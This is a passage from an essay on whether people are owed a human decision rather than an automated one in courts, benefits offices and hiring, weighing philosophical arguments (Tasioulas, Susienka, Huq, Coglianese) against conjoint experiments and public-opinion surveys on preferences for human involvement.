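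Tasioulas illustrates reciprocity with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One hurries between enslaved patients and prescribes without explanation, while the other treats free citizens, learns from them, explains the illness, and prescribes nothing until they agree. Similarly, each side in a trial argues that it kept to the law, and the judge shows in her reasons that she has considered what they said. Plato's example also qualifies the contrast between cancer and crime, because a patient who does not care who reads her scan may still care very much about having a partner in deciding what to do next.

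Tasioulas leaves open the possibility that courts should sometimes use AI judges, because greater consistency might outweigh what they lack. He discusses an American study of asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Applicants assigned to the first judge had someone who could answer for the decision, but that would be little comfort if the decision depended on which judge they were assigned.

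### Judges who could stand trial

A related argument concerns what the decider has at risk. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect that the case for human judgement based on catching errors will "wear thin" as technology improves. They look for one that will last:

1. In a democracy, people who make decisions should be open to the effects of such decisions themselves, so that decider and decision subject could in principle change places.
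2. A machine cannot change places with a defendant.
3. So a machine should not judge defendants, however well it does it.

One argument for human decisions is role-reversibility, meaning that the people who judge could also be judged under the same law. The main example is the criminal jury, whose members can look at the accused and think that they might have been in his position. On this view, the verdict is an act of self-rule because the jurors live under the law they apply. By this reasoning, the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

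Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, a judge who could one day be a defendant has a reason not to be cruel. A machine with no inclination to cruelty may not need that restraint. Human judges would still have to be open to judgement themselves, but machines would not.

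The best reason for a human decision that does not rest on accuracy is an end that a machine could not achieve. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that mercy is such an end, that role-reversibility makes it easier, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. Whether mercy can be automated depends on what it means. If it means a lighter sentence where compassion calls for one, software as good as the best judge would give it, and Tasioulas notes that sentencing guidelines can already make repentance a ground for leniency. Software can't show mercy in the sense of one vulnerable person choosing to spare another. But the prisoner would be released on the same day whether a person or software reduced the sentence, so the value of mercy in this second sense must lie in the relationship between the two people.

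Role-reversibility is also hard to apply to some human decisions. A judge who is a citizen cannot apply for asylum in her own country, and an adult judge cannot become a fourteen-year-old defendant. One could say that the first judge might have been born elsewhere and that the second was once fourteen. That looser test allows human judges and still excludes machines, but it is further from the original idea that the roles could actually reverse.

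### Choices with no single best answer

Some choices may have several answers, none better than the others, so it may not make sense to ask whether a machine decides as well as a person. Tasioulas gives the example of choosing a career. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but there need not be one profession that is best for her overall, because the values involved are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale.

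Tasioulas thinks official decisions can have more than one reasonable answer. In a bail decision, which some writers treat as a forecast of whether the accused will flee or reoffend, a judge may also have to consider how serious the charge is and what will happen to the defendant's children if he goes to jail. Two judges can weigh these differently without either being wrong, so some of the variation that looks like error is acceptable disagreement. Tasioulas suggests that people should make such choices themselves because doing so expresses and develops their characters.

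The chance to develop one's character through choice is a good reason to let people choose their own careers. It is a much weaker reason to let a judge choose between two acceptable outcomes for a defendant, who bears the consequences. Tasioulas recognises that the wish for autonomy conflicts with the demand to treat like cases alike, and does not claim that either always takes priority.

A better argument for human involvement here is that when either outcome is reasonable, someone has to choose, and in a democracy whoever chooses should act for the public. But the public can decide once how much weight to give a defendant's children, and software can apply that choice to everyone. People then keep authority over values, and the outcome no longer depends on which judge hears the case. As with late claims at the benefits office, a person has to decide again only when a case raises something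 nobody foresaw.

### What deciders and citizens lose

Susienka also argues that handing grave decisions to software harms the people who do it. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy depends on citizens having a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. People develop that sense, and the abilities that go with it, by taking part. If software infers what they want and acts on it, they may come to feel that public decisions have nothing to do with them. Susienka regards this as a political danger and also as a loss of dignity, because people then fail to exercise capacities central to a human life.

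She adds that applying a law to real people continually reminds judges to ask whether it is a good law. Juries have sometimes refused to convict under laws they thought unjust. Software that applied an unjust law as accurately as the best judge would never question whether the law was good.

Much of this is a prediction about what automation does to people, and Susienka offers little evidence for it beyond its plausibility. Caseworkers would lose practice at deciding benefit claims, but most citizens have never decided one. Tasioulas likewise worries that people who stop deciding cases will lose the ability to criticise the software that decides them.

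Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't give each claimant a right to a human decision. The office might preserve its caseworkers' skills and sense of responsibility by giving them 500 of the 10,000 claims each month, chosen at random, and letting the software decide the other 9,500. The prediction is also in tension with Susienka's willingness to let people choose an AI judge. A defendant can give up his own claim to recognition respect, but if judges lose something too, his consent may not cover their loss.

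### Huq's case against a general right

All these arguments might support a right to a human decision, a legal or moral claim to have a person make certain decisions or review them on request. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq examines whether anything justifies such a right against the state, focusing on decisions that give people benefits or coerce them. He concludes that no justification works in general.

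Huq first finds that machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. Assuming equal accuracy removes that issue here, along with much of the case for letting people give their side of the story. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official discovered the mistake. Huq replies that others would appeal without good grounds and sometimes win, so review could add as many errors as it removed. But if the software can process Taylor's explanation and act on it, there is no need to settle whether human review reduces errors.

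Perhaps taking part in a decision about oneself has value even when it doesn't change the outcome. The best legal evidence for this is the right of American defendants to represent themselves, which they have even if they do worse without a lawyer. But Huq thinks the right mainly protects a defendant's choice of who speaks for him. He also observes that court procedure is so baffling to most defendants that a human trial may be as opaque to them as an algorithm. He admits in a note that he may have no complete answer to someone who simply believes that a state is legitimate only if people take part in legal decisions about them, though he doesn't find this belief compelling.

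Huq distrusts appeals to "dignity" that don't define the word, and cites a survey that found the US Supreme Court using it in five different senses. He also argues that being judged by a person can itself be an indignity. A claimant has to have her flaws "aired and evaluated by a powerful stranger", who may turn against her for bad reasons or simply dislike her, and other people may learn about them. An impersonal decision would spare her that.

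Susienka could answer that a contemptuous caseworker had a duty to show the claimant recognition respect and failed in it. This is true, but a right to a human decision sends claimants to actual caseworkers, who may show respect or contempt, while software shows neither. Tasioulas says that human judgement at least contains the possibility of something better, and that this gives people a valuable kind of hope. The value of that hope depends on how often officials fulfil it, and it may be small in an office where caseworkers spend two minutes on each file. Letting claimants choose would help, because those who would rather not face a stranger could stay with the software.

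Huq next considers whether the state owes people reasons. He notes that it often gives none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that designers build reasons into an algorithm when they choose its goals and data. The state's existing practice is weak evidence that it owes no reasons, because people may be wrong to tolerate unexplained decisions. The second point is stronger, but it doesn't meet Tasioulas's demand that someone answer for the individual case.

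Another complaint is that software treats people as members of groups. Susienka objects to being judged by her postcode or by what her parents did. Huq replies that the state reasonably relies on generalisations all the time, for instance when it makes everyone wear a seatbelt. He accepts that blame may be different, and gives the example of a computer screen that is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who knows this and someone who looks at the screen may both believe that it is blue now, but only the second person's belief would change if it weren't. Similarly, a forged payslip is evidence of what one claimant did. A statistic about people like her would count against her even if she were honest, so punishing people on such statistics gives them no reason to behave well.

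This is a good argument against finding someone guilty of fraud because of her postcode. But it applies to the evidence used, not to whether a person or software weighs it. A caseworker who relies on postcodes treats the claimant no better than software that does the same, and software can examine her payslips instead.

Finally, Huq looks at effects on society, such as the concentration of power in organisations that own large amounts of data. He shares this concern but doubts that scattered individuals could fix the problem by each requesting a human decision. He thinks people would do better with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a decision from a system that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality.

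Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* also gives examples of what an audit could catch that case-by-case review might miss. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams because of the pandemic and used data to estimate grades for some 175,000 students. If students could appeal only one by one, wealthier families would probably appeal more often, and unfairly high grades at their schools would stand. An auditor could examine the whole system. In Michigan, revenue from the unemployment agency's fraud penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million under MIDAS. An auditor might have asked whether the agency stood to gain from the errors, a question that a reviewer reading a single file would have had no reason to ask.

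Huq has a strong case against a general right to a human decision, but his opponents mostly want something narrower. Susienka argues for a right in at least some high-stakes cases, and Tasioulas wants to judge each proposal separately. A reason that applies only to prison sentences fails Huq's test but may still be a good reason for human judges to do the sentencing. Huq would also keep machines away from ethical or morally charged decisions, but he bases this on technical limits, so the restriction would lapse if a machine could make such decisions as well as the best human. Huq and Susienka really disagree about that case, because Susienka's objection would still apply.

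### A right to a better decision

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses Huq's analysis. He thinks people should insist on the better decision, whether human or automated, and that governments should test and audit their systems to find out which is better. If software does better in the ways that matter, he sees a prima facie case against any right to an inferior human decision.

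Coglianese's principle of a right to the better decision gives clear guidance when one side is more accurate and nothing else counts. When the caseworker and the software are equally accurate, it favours neither, unless "better" also covers how the decision is made. Susienka could accept the principle and say that a criminal sentence is better when a person has borne the weight of imposing it. The principle therefore cannot show on its own that machines should decide, because that conclusion also depends on Huq's finding that nothing besides accuracy counts.

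Coglianese also thinks that demands for human decisions may fade, and that people may eventually claim a right to machine decisions instead. He observes that Carvana, an American used-car company, advertises how easily people can sell a car through its app. On eBay, customers who have used the automated tool for resolving disputes are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. People who now wait years for an official to decide their case might well prefer an automated decision. Huq similarly suggests that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to the next generation.

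The forecast may be right, especially for routine claims. But how people feel about selling a car is a poor guide to how they will feel about losing custody of a child, and surveys still find a strong preference for human involvement in some decisions. A change in preferences also wouldn't settle the moral question, since people can get used to a real loss. A 2021 poll found that about half of Europeans would replace some of their legislators with AI, but Susienka takes this as a reason to ask how people came to trust each other so little.

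### Decider, explainer, or someone who answers

An office that accepts one of these arguments still has to work out what it must provide. The table shows which decisions each argument would cover, if it succeeds, and what a person would then have to do.

| Argument | Decisions covered | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moral weight | Grave decisions by someone with a duty to the decision subject | Endorse the decision, with the power to refuse, and communicate it |
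| True reasons | Decisions that apply the law to someone | Nothing, if the software can give the reasons that produced its decision |
| Answerability and reciprocity | Legal decisions, above all in court | Decide the case and answer for it to the person affected |
| Role-reversibility | Judgements in a citizen's name, above all jury verdicts | Decide, while being subject to the same law |
| No single best answer | Choices between values with no common scale | Set the policy, and decide cases that it does not foresee |
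| Self-government | Public decisions taken together | Decide enough cases to stay capable and responsible |
| Well-calibrated machine | Any decision that a machine is fit to make | Audit the system and answer for its performance |

Few of these arguments support having a person explain a decision she had no part in. A caseworker who telephones a claimant to go through the software's reasons may be kind and useful, and she would satisfy the weaker form of the dignity argument if software couldn't explain itself as well as she can. But in Susienka's view she is only reporting a result. Tasioulas would want to know whether the reasons she gives are the real ones, and even if they are, she can't answer for a decision she didn't make.

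None of these reasons requires a person to decide all 10,000 claims. Suppose the software approves 8,000 and refuses 2,000, and 200 of the refusals would leave a family unable to pay for food or rent. An approval takes nothing from the claimant, so it doesn't need a person to bear the weight of the decision. Most of the other refusals apply a fixed income limit and have modest effects. Susienka's argument is strongest for the 200, provided that a caseworker's role includes a duty of care like a doctor's. For those families, the office would need a caseworker with enough time to understand their circumstances, the authority to overrule the software, and the willingness to tell them the decision herself. It would also need a way for other claimants to argue that their cases are just as serious, because otherwise the software would determine which claimants get a human decision.

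## What the public wants, and why

Most people say they want a person involved in important decisions. Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Even then, 81% wanted to rely on AI and a human together, 14% on a human alone, and 3% on AI alone.

That doesn't mean that 95% of Americans value a human reading for its own sake, because the question said that the AI was better than a human, but not that the AI alone was better than the two together. A patient who thinks two readers will catch more tumours than one wants the human for accuracy. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest she may be mistaken, but accuracy is still her reason for wanting the human.

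To learn why people want a human reviewer, researchers have to separate the desire for a human from the expectation that a human will be accurate. They mainly use conjoint experiments to do this.

### How a conjoint experiment works

If the benefits office asks claimants how much they care about having a caseworker decide, most will probably say they care a lot, and say the same about accuracy and speed. In a conjoint experiment, they have to choose. A claimant might see a table describing two imaginary systems. In System A, software decides alone, gets 10% of claims wrong and answers the same day. In System B, a caseworker decides, gets 20% wrong and takes two weeks. She picks one and then sees another pair.

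A computer sets each feature at random, independently of the others, so over thousands of choices the systems with a caseworker are, on average, as accurate and as fast as those without one. If claimants still choose the systems with a caseworker more often, the reason must be the caseworker or something claimants assume a caseworker brings.

Researchers usually report an average marginal component effect, which is how much changing one feature of an option changes, on average, the chance that people choose it. If claimants choose systems with a caseworker 60% of the time and systems without one 40% of the time, the effect is 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

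An average effect reflects both how many people hold a preference and how strongly they hold it, so an effect of 20 points doesn't show that a majority prefers caseworkers. Suppose 60 of 100 claimants slightly prefer software, and are 5 points less likely to choose a system if it has a caseworker. The other 40 strongly prefer a caseworker, and are 60 points more likely to choose a system that has one. The average effect is 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 60 = 21 points in favour of caseworkers, although most claimants prefer software.

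The size of an effect also depends on the range of values researchers test. Cutting errors from 30% to 10% will change more choices than cutting them from 12% to 10%. A claim that people care as much about human review as about accuracy therefore means little unless it includes the size of the accuracy difference.

When forced to choose, people can contradict their stated priorities. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked Americans what mattered most in decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. Equal treatment of racial groups was the top priority for 26%, and avoiding wrongful detention was for 20%. But when the same people chose between decision-makers, closing a 20-point gap between the groups' wrongful detention rates influenced their choices no more than lowering both rates by three points.

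### Two theories of why procedure matters

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, by Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt, uses a hiring experiment to test two theories from the psychology of justice. According to the error-correction theory, people value a procedure because it gives them some control over the outcome. For example, a claimant refused by software wants the right to appeal because the refusal may be wrong and an appeal could get her the money. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker developed this idea in the 1970s.

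According to the standing theory, which Allan Lind and Tom Tyler set out in 1988, people also infer from a procedure what an authority thinks of them. An office that listens to a claimant treats her as a member of the community whose view counts. If it refuses her claim without a hearing, she may infer the opposite and resent it, even if the refusal was correct.

Some older experiments are hard to explain by error correction alone. As Wang and colleagues recount, Folger found in 1977 that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found in 1990 that people judged a procedure fairer if they could give their views, even when it was too late to change the decision.

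Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve them appreciably. They seemed to want some control, even if it wasn't enough to fix the algorithm's mistakes. But they were using the algorithm to make forecasts, and a claimant whose income depends on an algorithm is in a different position.

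Both theories may be partly true. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) cites research suggesting that fair procedures seem legitimate partly because they produce more accurate results. A review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) also found that fair treatment matters most to people who receive a bad outcome.

The two theories predict different responses when a system makes more mistakes. If applicants want an appeal because it can reverse wrongful rejections, they should want it more when 30% of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected than when 10% are. If they want an appeal because it shows respect, the error rate should make little difference.

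### The hiring experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 American job seekers through Prolific, an online panel, in 2026. Each participant compared eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. In each system, the AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The systems also differed in whether they had an explanation, an appeal to a human after rejection, an opt-out that let applicants ask for a human from the start, and an independent audit for bias.

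Involving a human affected people's choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The table shows each feature's average effect and how much it changed as the error rate rose.

| Feature added | Average effect on choice, in points | Change in the effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | +27.2 | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) |
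| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to +2.2) |
| Opt-out | +12.9 | +0.5 (−1.6 to +2.6) |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 (−1.1 to +3.0) |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 (−0.9 to +3.2) |

A small or noisy study can miss a real change, so a result too small to distinguish from chance does not prove that nothing changed. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test. They decided before examining the data that a change of less than five points in either direction would be negligible. They then checked whether each confidence interval fell entirely within that range, and the intervals for appeal, opt-out, explanation and audit all did.

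Appeal is the clearest case, because its obvious purpose is to reverse wrong decisions. Yet the effect of an appeal on a system's chance of being chosen rose by only 0.1 points when the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. By a rough calculation, error correction predicts a rise of about 14 points. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections lowered a system's chance of being chosen by about 1.4 points. If applicants expect appeals to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, an appeal would save 5% of qualified applicants at a 10% error rate, which should be worth about 7 points, and 15% at a 30% error rate, which should be worth about 21 points.

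Human involvement was the only feature that failed the equivalence test. If people valued it because it corrects errors, its value should rise with the error rate, but it was 28.5 percentage points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20%, and 23.9 at 30%. These results don't show that people want a human less when the software is worse, because the value didn't fall steadily and the drop was not significant in a second standard model, which measures effects in odds instead of percentage points. The results give no sign that the value of a human rises with errors, but they don't establish that it stays the same.

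The size of the human effect is also hard to explain by error correction. At 1.4 points for each percentage point of errors, eliminating every mistake from a system with a 10% error rate would be worth about 14 points. Human involvement was worth twice that. The 14-point estimate extrapolates beyond the error rates in the experiment, and people may place extra value on a system that never makes mistakes. Even so, unless respondents disbelieved the error rates they were shown, they seem to have wanted something from a human besides fewer wrongful rejections.

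If applicants wanted a human to catch wrongful rejections, they should have valued human involvement much less when the AI screens applicants first, because the human never sees the people it rejects. A human can reverse a wrongful rejection when the AI only makes suggestions. But AI screening followed by a human decision raised the chance of being chosen by 25.7 points, against 28.7 for AI suggestions, and the difference did not grow with the error rate. Perhaps some respondents read "human decides" and did not think about which applicants would reach the human.

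An appeal was worth slightly more, by 2.5 points, when a human had made the original decision, although this difference also disappeared in the second model. If people only wanted some human to look at their case, an appeal should have been worth less in that situation.

Wang and colleagues list explanations that their design can't rule out. Applicants may expect appeals to work worse in a bad system. Someone who thinks that appeals reverse 75% of wrongful rejections at a careful employer, but only 25% at a careless one, would expect an appeal to save 7.5% of qualified applicants whether the employer wrongly rejects 10% of them or 30%. If she valued appeals only for the errors they correct, she would value them equally in both cases. Applicants may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests.

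It is also unclear whether respondents read the error rate that the table gave for each hiring system as the rate before or after the human's decision. If they read it as the AI's own rate, they could have preferred a human because many wrongful rejections were left for the human to prevent. That could not have been their reason if they read it as the final rate, which already accounted for the human's decisions.

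The choices were also hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing to get the features they preferred. In practice, a human decision may mean a longer wait. But experience with automated hiring did not seem to change the preference. About three-quarters of respondents said an AI system had already evaluated them, and they valued having a human involved about as much as the others did.

### Experiments where a human mattered less

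Other conjoint experiments have found a much weaker preference. Bansak and Paulson surveyed about 9,000 Americans, who each compared ten pairs of deciders for either pretrial release or bank loans. In one part of the experiment, every pair consisted of a human and an algorithm. Their performance figures were drawn at random from the same ranges, so neither was better on average. Respondents were 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the human for pretrial release and 4.3 points more likely for loans. An algorithm could make up for the pretrial gap if the share of its released defendants who committed crimes was eight percentage points lower than the human's.

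*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) asked an online panel of 2,143 people in Britain about systems for issuing work visas and residents' parking permits. The survey varied how much of each decision the algorithm made, from 100% down to 25%. Giving the human a larger share never raised a system's chance of being chosen by more than four percentage points. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% increased that chance by 11 to 18 points, and removing the right to appeal reduced it by 9 to 12. For visas, a cost of £1,000 per application instead of £10 reduced it by 20 points.

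Horvath and colleagues also expected people to want more human involvement when the algorithm was less accurate, but found little evidence that they did. This agrees with the hiring experiment, although the estimates were less precise.

Their oddest result concerns parking permits that councils give out according to need and caring responsibilities, which leave officials a lot of discretion. Respondents liked systems in which the human made 25% of the decision best, and those with more human involvement did hardly any better than those with none. This is surprising if people want humans to handle decisions that call for judgement. Respondents may have worried about favouritism, but the preference for 25% was only four points and was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that people distrust discretion.

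A human made a difference of 27 points to American job seekers but at most four to British permit respondents. The wording of the British survey may explain part of the gap. It is hard to picture someone making 25% of a decision. Also, even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, "an administrator" still "processes the application", so respondents were comparing different amounts of human involvement and never saw an option without any.

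The respondents' position may also matter. The job seekers imagined a system judging them, while Bansak and Paulson's respondents, like the British respondents in the visa task, judged deciders as members of the public. The human option also differed. Job seekers could choose a human helped by an AI, but Bansak and Paulson offered only a human or an algorithm, so people who like combinations, as most of Quinnipiac's respondents did, could not choose one.

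Some studies find that people prefer automated decisions to human ones. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe one in which students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. In another, Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force employed few Black officers. These people seem to have been thinking about the particular humans who would otherwise decide, and how they might be treated by them.

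People will also sacrifice only so much for good procedure in general. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two conjoint studies of more than 3,000 Germans, who compared algorithms for predicting burglaries or skin cancer. Participants gave up transparency and citizen involvement in designing the algorithm for small gains in how many real cases it detected. Neither feature means that a human makes the decision, but the standing theory would predict that people would be less willing to give them up.

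### What people assume about humans and machines

Respondents who are told that a human and an algorithm are equally accurate may not believe it. Bansak and Paulson also asked respondents which kind of decider does better in the real world. In the pretrial scenario, about 40% said that humans are both fairer and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the human 63% of the time. About 33% said the same of algorithms, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. The average preference for humans came mainly from people who believed that humans perform better.

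If respondents had relied only on the figures in front of them, their beliefs about the real world should have made no difference. Perhaps they adjusted the figures towards what they already thought, in which case the 7.6-point preference would be largely a preference for accuracy. But people who like human judges for other reasons may also tell themselves that human judges are more accurate.

An American survey of about 4,000 people supports the first reading. In the survey, described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm for one of four decisions and let them switch. With no information about accuracy, 65% chose the human. When told that the two were equally accurate, respondents split almost evenly. Much of the initial preference for a human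 therefore seems to have come from an assumption that algorithms make more mistakes.

Overall, 52.2% of these respondents chose the algorithm, but the share varied with the terms offered. It was 61% when the algorithm was cheaper or paid more, and 43% when the price was the same. People also tended to stay with the decider they started with, so an office could influence the result by choosing the default.

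The majority's choice varied across the four decisions. For a traffic fine of several hundred dollars, 56% chose a human, while 56.4% chose the algorithm for a coffee-shop gift card. Brookings attributes this difference to the stakes, but 58.4% also chose the algorithm for a bank loan, where the stakes are much higher than for a gift card. Another possible reason is that a traffic court decides whether someone has done wrong. That would fit Tasioulas's view that having a human decide matters more in criminal sentencing than in medical diagnosis, although an experiment with only four decisions can't establish that this is the reason.

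Hermstrüwer and Langenbach measured people's beliefs about accuracy instead of trying to control them. They gave 1,598 Americans descriptions of government procedures for police patrols, school admissions and refugee placement. Each participant read about one degree of human involvement, then rated how fair and how accurate the procedure was on scales from 1 to 7.

| Procedure | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
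|---|---|---|
| Human decides alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Human always makes their own assessment alongside the computer's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human usually relies on the computer's assessment | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Computer decides alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated the computer alone as the least fair option, although they expected it to be about as accurate as a human alone. Its disadvantage in fairness remained about the same size when the researchers adjusted for expected accuracy, so people's dislike of removing the human had some other source. Expected accuracy explained much of their preference for a thorough human with a computer over a human alone.

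That is better evidence for a separate value in human decisions than a poll can give, but the effect is modest. The gap between human and computer was a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and even the fully automated procedure scored above the midpoint. Participants also rated fairness and accuracy one after the other, so their first rating may have influenced the second.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* reports a 2026 experiment with 302 participants. They were more willing to accept AI that holds people to existing moral standards, a narrower job called moral compliance, than AI that makes moral decisions. In explaining their views, 52% of those asked about moral decisions mentioned that each case is unique. Of those asked about compliance, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, twice the share in the other group.

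A claimant may want a caseworker because her case is unique. She expects a human to notice that her rent arrears began when her husband died, and expects software to miss it. She may want a better decision in her own case, even though she isn't asking for a lower error rate. If software noticed the death and gave it proper weight, she would no longer have this reason to want a caseworker.

People may also want reasoning that they can follow. *Position* (2026) asked respondents about equally accurate AI systems. One reasoned as a thoughtful person would and accurately explained how it had reached its answer. The others hid their process or reasoned like a machine. Most respondents preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 areas, including decisions about bail, scarce medical treatment and military targets. They cared much less when an AI was predicting the weather or scheduling a meeting.

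The areas where people wanted human-like reasoning resemble those where they want a human, so part of the demand for human deciders may be a demand for understandable reasons, which software could provide. However, the hiring experiment varied explanations and human involvement separately, and involving a human added about 27 points on average across systems with and without a "meaningful explanation". An explanation alone added less than half as much.

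### Attitudes from 2022 to 2026

People have not become more willing to let AI decide alone as it has improved and spread. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and to a new sample of similar size in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. Respondents said how each of seven decisions should be made, from spotting fake news to releasing a prisoner. The table gives the averages across the seven decisions.

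| Preferred way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to about 26%, but most people still wanted some combination of human and AI. Preferences depended heavily on the type of decision. In 2023, roughly 40% wanted no AI involved in decisions about releasing prisoners, ending medical therapy, choosing whom to interview for a job, or diagnosing illness. Only about 3% would let AI alone decide whether to end someone's therapy.

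The timing suggests that ChatGPT and the publicity around it made people more cautious, but a survey repeated once can't rule out other causes. Baumann and colleagues also found that people with university degrees accepted AI about as much as before, while those with less education became more critical. The survey did not ask people to assume that AI and humans were equally accurate, so some may simply have come to expect more mistakes from AI.

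More recent American surveys also show wariness. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved. The share who would let AI assist but not make the final decision was 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

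People still object even though most of them have now used AI. In the same survey, 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and 27% used AI every day. People can be happy to draft a letter with AI and still not want it to decide a parole case. According to Quinnipiac University, the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

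Opinions of what AI can do have not followed its progress either. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement. On several tasks, more people now said that AI does about as well as a human, and fewer said it does better. The view that AI is worse than people at recommending whom to hire hardly changed. If people want a human involved partly because they think software is less accurate, better software will not reduce that wish until they believe it is better.

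Some surveys also measure a wish to interact with a person, which can be satisfied without a human making the decision. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of 2,122 American adults wanted a legal right to interact with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. A benefits office could grant that wish by putting a caseworker on the telephone while software made every decision. The survey doesn't show how many people would be satisfied with that.

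### Valuing a human for its own sake

The experiments give good reason to think that people want more from a human than a lower error rate. Job seekers valued a human no more when the system made many mistakes than when it made few. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants thought full automation less fair, and expected accuracy did not explain why. But a human can have instrumental value that is unrelated to the error rate. An applicant may want a human because she hopes to charm him, or because she distrusts the company that sells the software.

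The standing theory doesn't show that human review has intrinsic value either. If a claimant wants a caseworker because a human hearing makes her feel respected, she values the hearing for that feeling or for the message it sends. Someone who holds the strong dignitary view would want the caseworker even if the claimant felt no different and never found out who had decided. Wang and colleagues say their results are consistent with people valuing procedure "partly for its own sake", but they contrast this with valuing it only because it corrects errors. They acknowledge that respect, dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same pattern.

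The offenders Dhami studied preferred a human judge even if that meant more errors, which comes closer to the strong view. But a guilty defendant has little reason to want an accurate court, and may prefer a human judge because a human could be lenient.

A sharper experiment would rule out differences in results one at a time. Researchers could tell respondents that, over 10,000 past claims, the caseworker reached the same decision as the software every time, wrote the same letter and took the same number of days. They could check whether respondents believed this by paying them for correctly predicting how many of the next hundred decisions the caseworker would change. People who predicted zero and still chose the caseworker would lack most of the instrumental reasons for that choice. The older studies of voice did something similar by letting people speak after the decision, but none of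 the experiments described here has done it for a human decider.

Even that experiment would leave some uncertainty, because people often can't say whether they want something for itself or for a benefit they have always associated with it. Someone who has only ever received mercy, patience or a fair hearing from other people may still choose a human after the experimenter has ruled out all three.

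## What a human role costs

Claimants may have good reasons to want a human decision even if it is no more accurate, but a caseworker's time costs money. She may also delay payments, introduce mistakes, and treat similar families differently, and other people wait while she works. To judge whether a human role is worth having, an office needs to know roughly what it gives up.

### Trading accuracy for use

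People may be more willing to use software if they can overrule it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 participants in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Each participant predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked in a national maths test, using short profiles that included family background and favourite subject. They chose to get estimates from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and used only human estimates within two percentiles of the model's. One group had to submit each estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it. Everyone earned more for accurate predictions.

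Participants who couldn't adjust the algorithm's estimates chose to use them 66% of the time. Being able to adjust them raised that share by 7 percentage points and made people more confident in their predictions. But it also increased the average error of those predictions from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

These participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply accepting what they saw. But they were less likely to change estimates that missed by 26 percentiles or more (60%, against 64% of the others), and they changed those estimates by smaller amounts. They received no feedback and had no information that the model lacked, so a caseworker who can telephone a claimant might do better.

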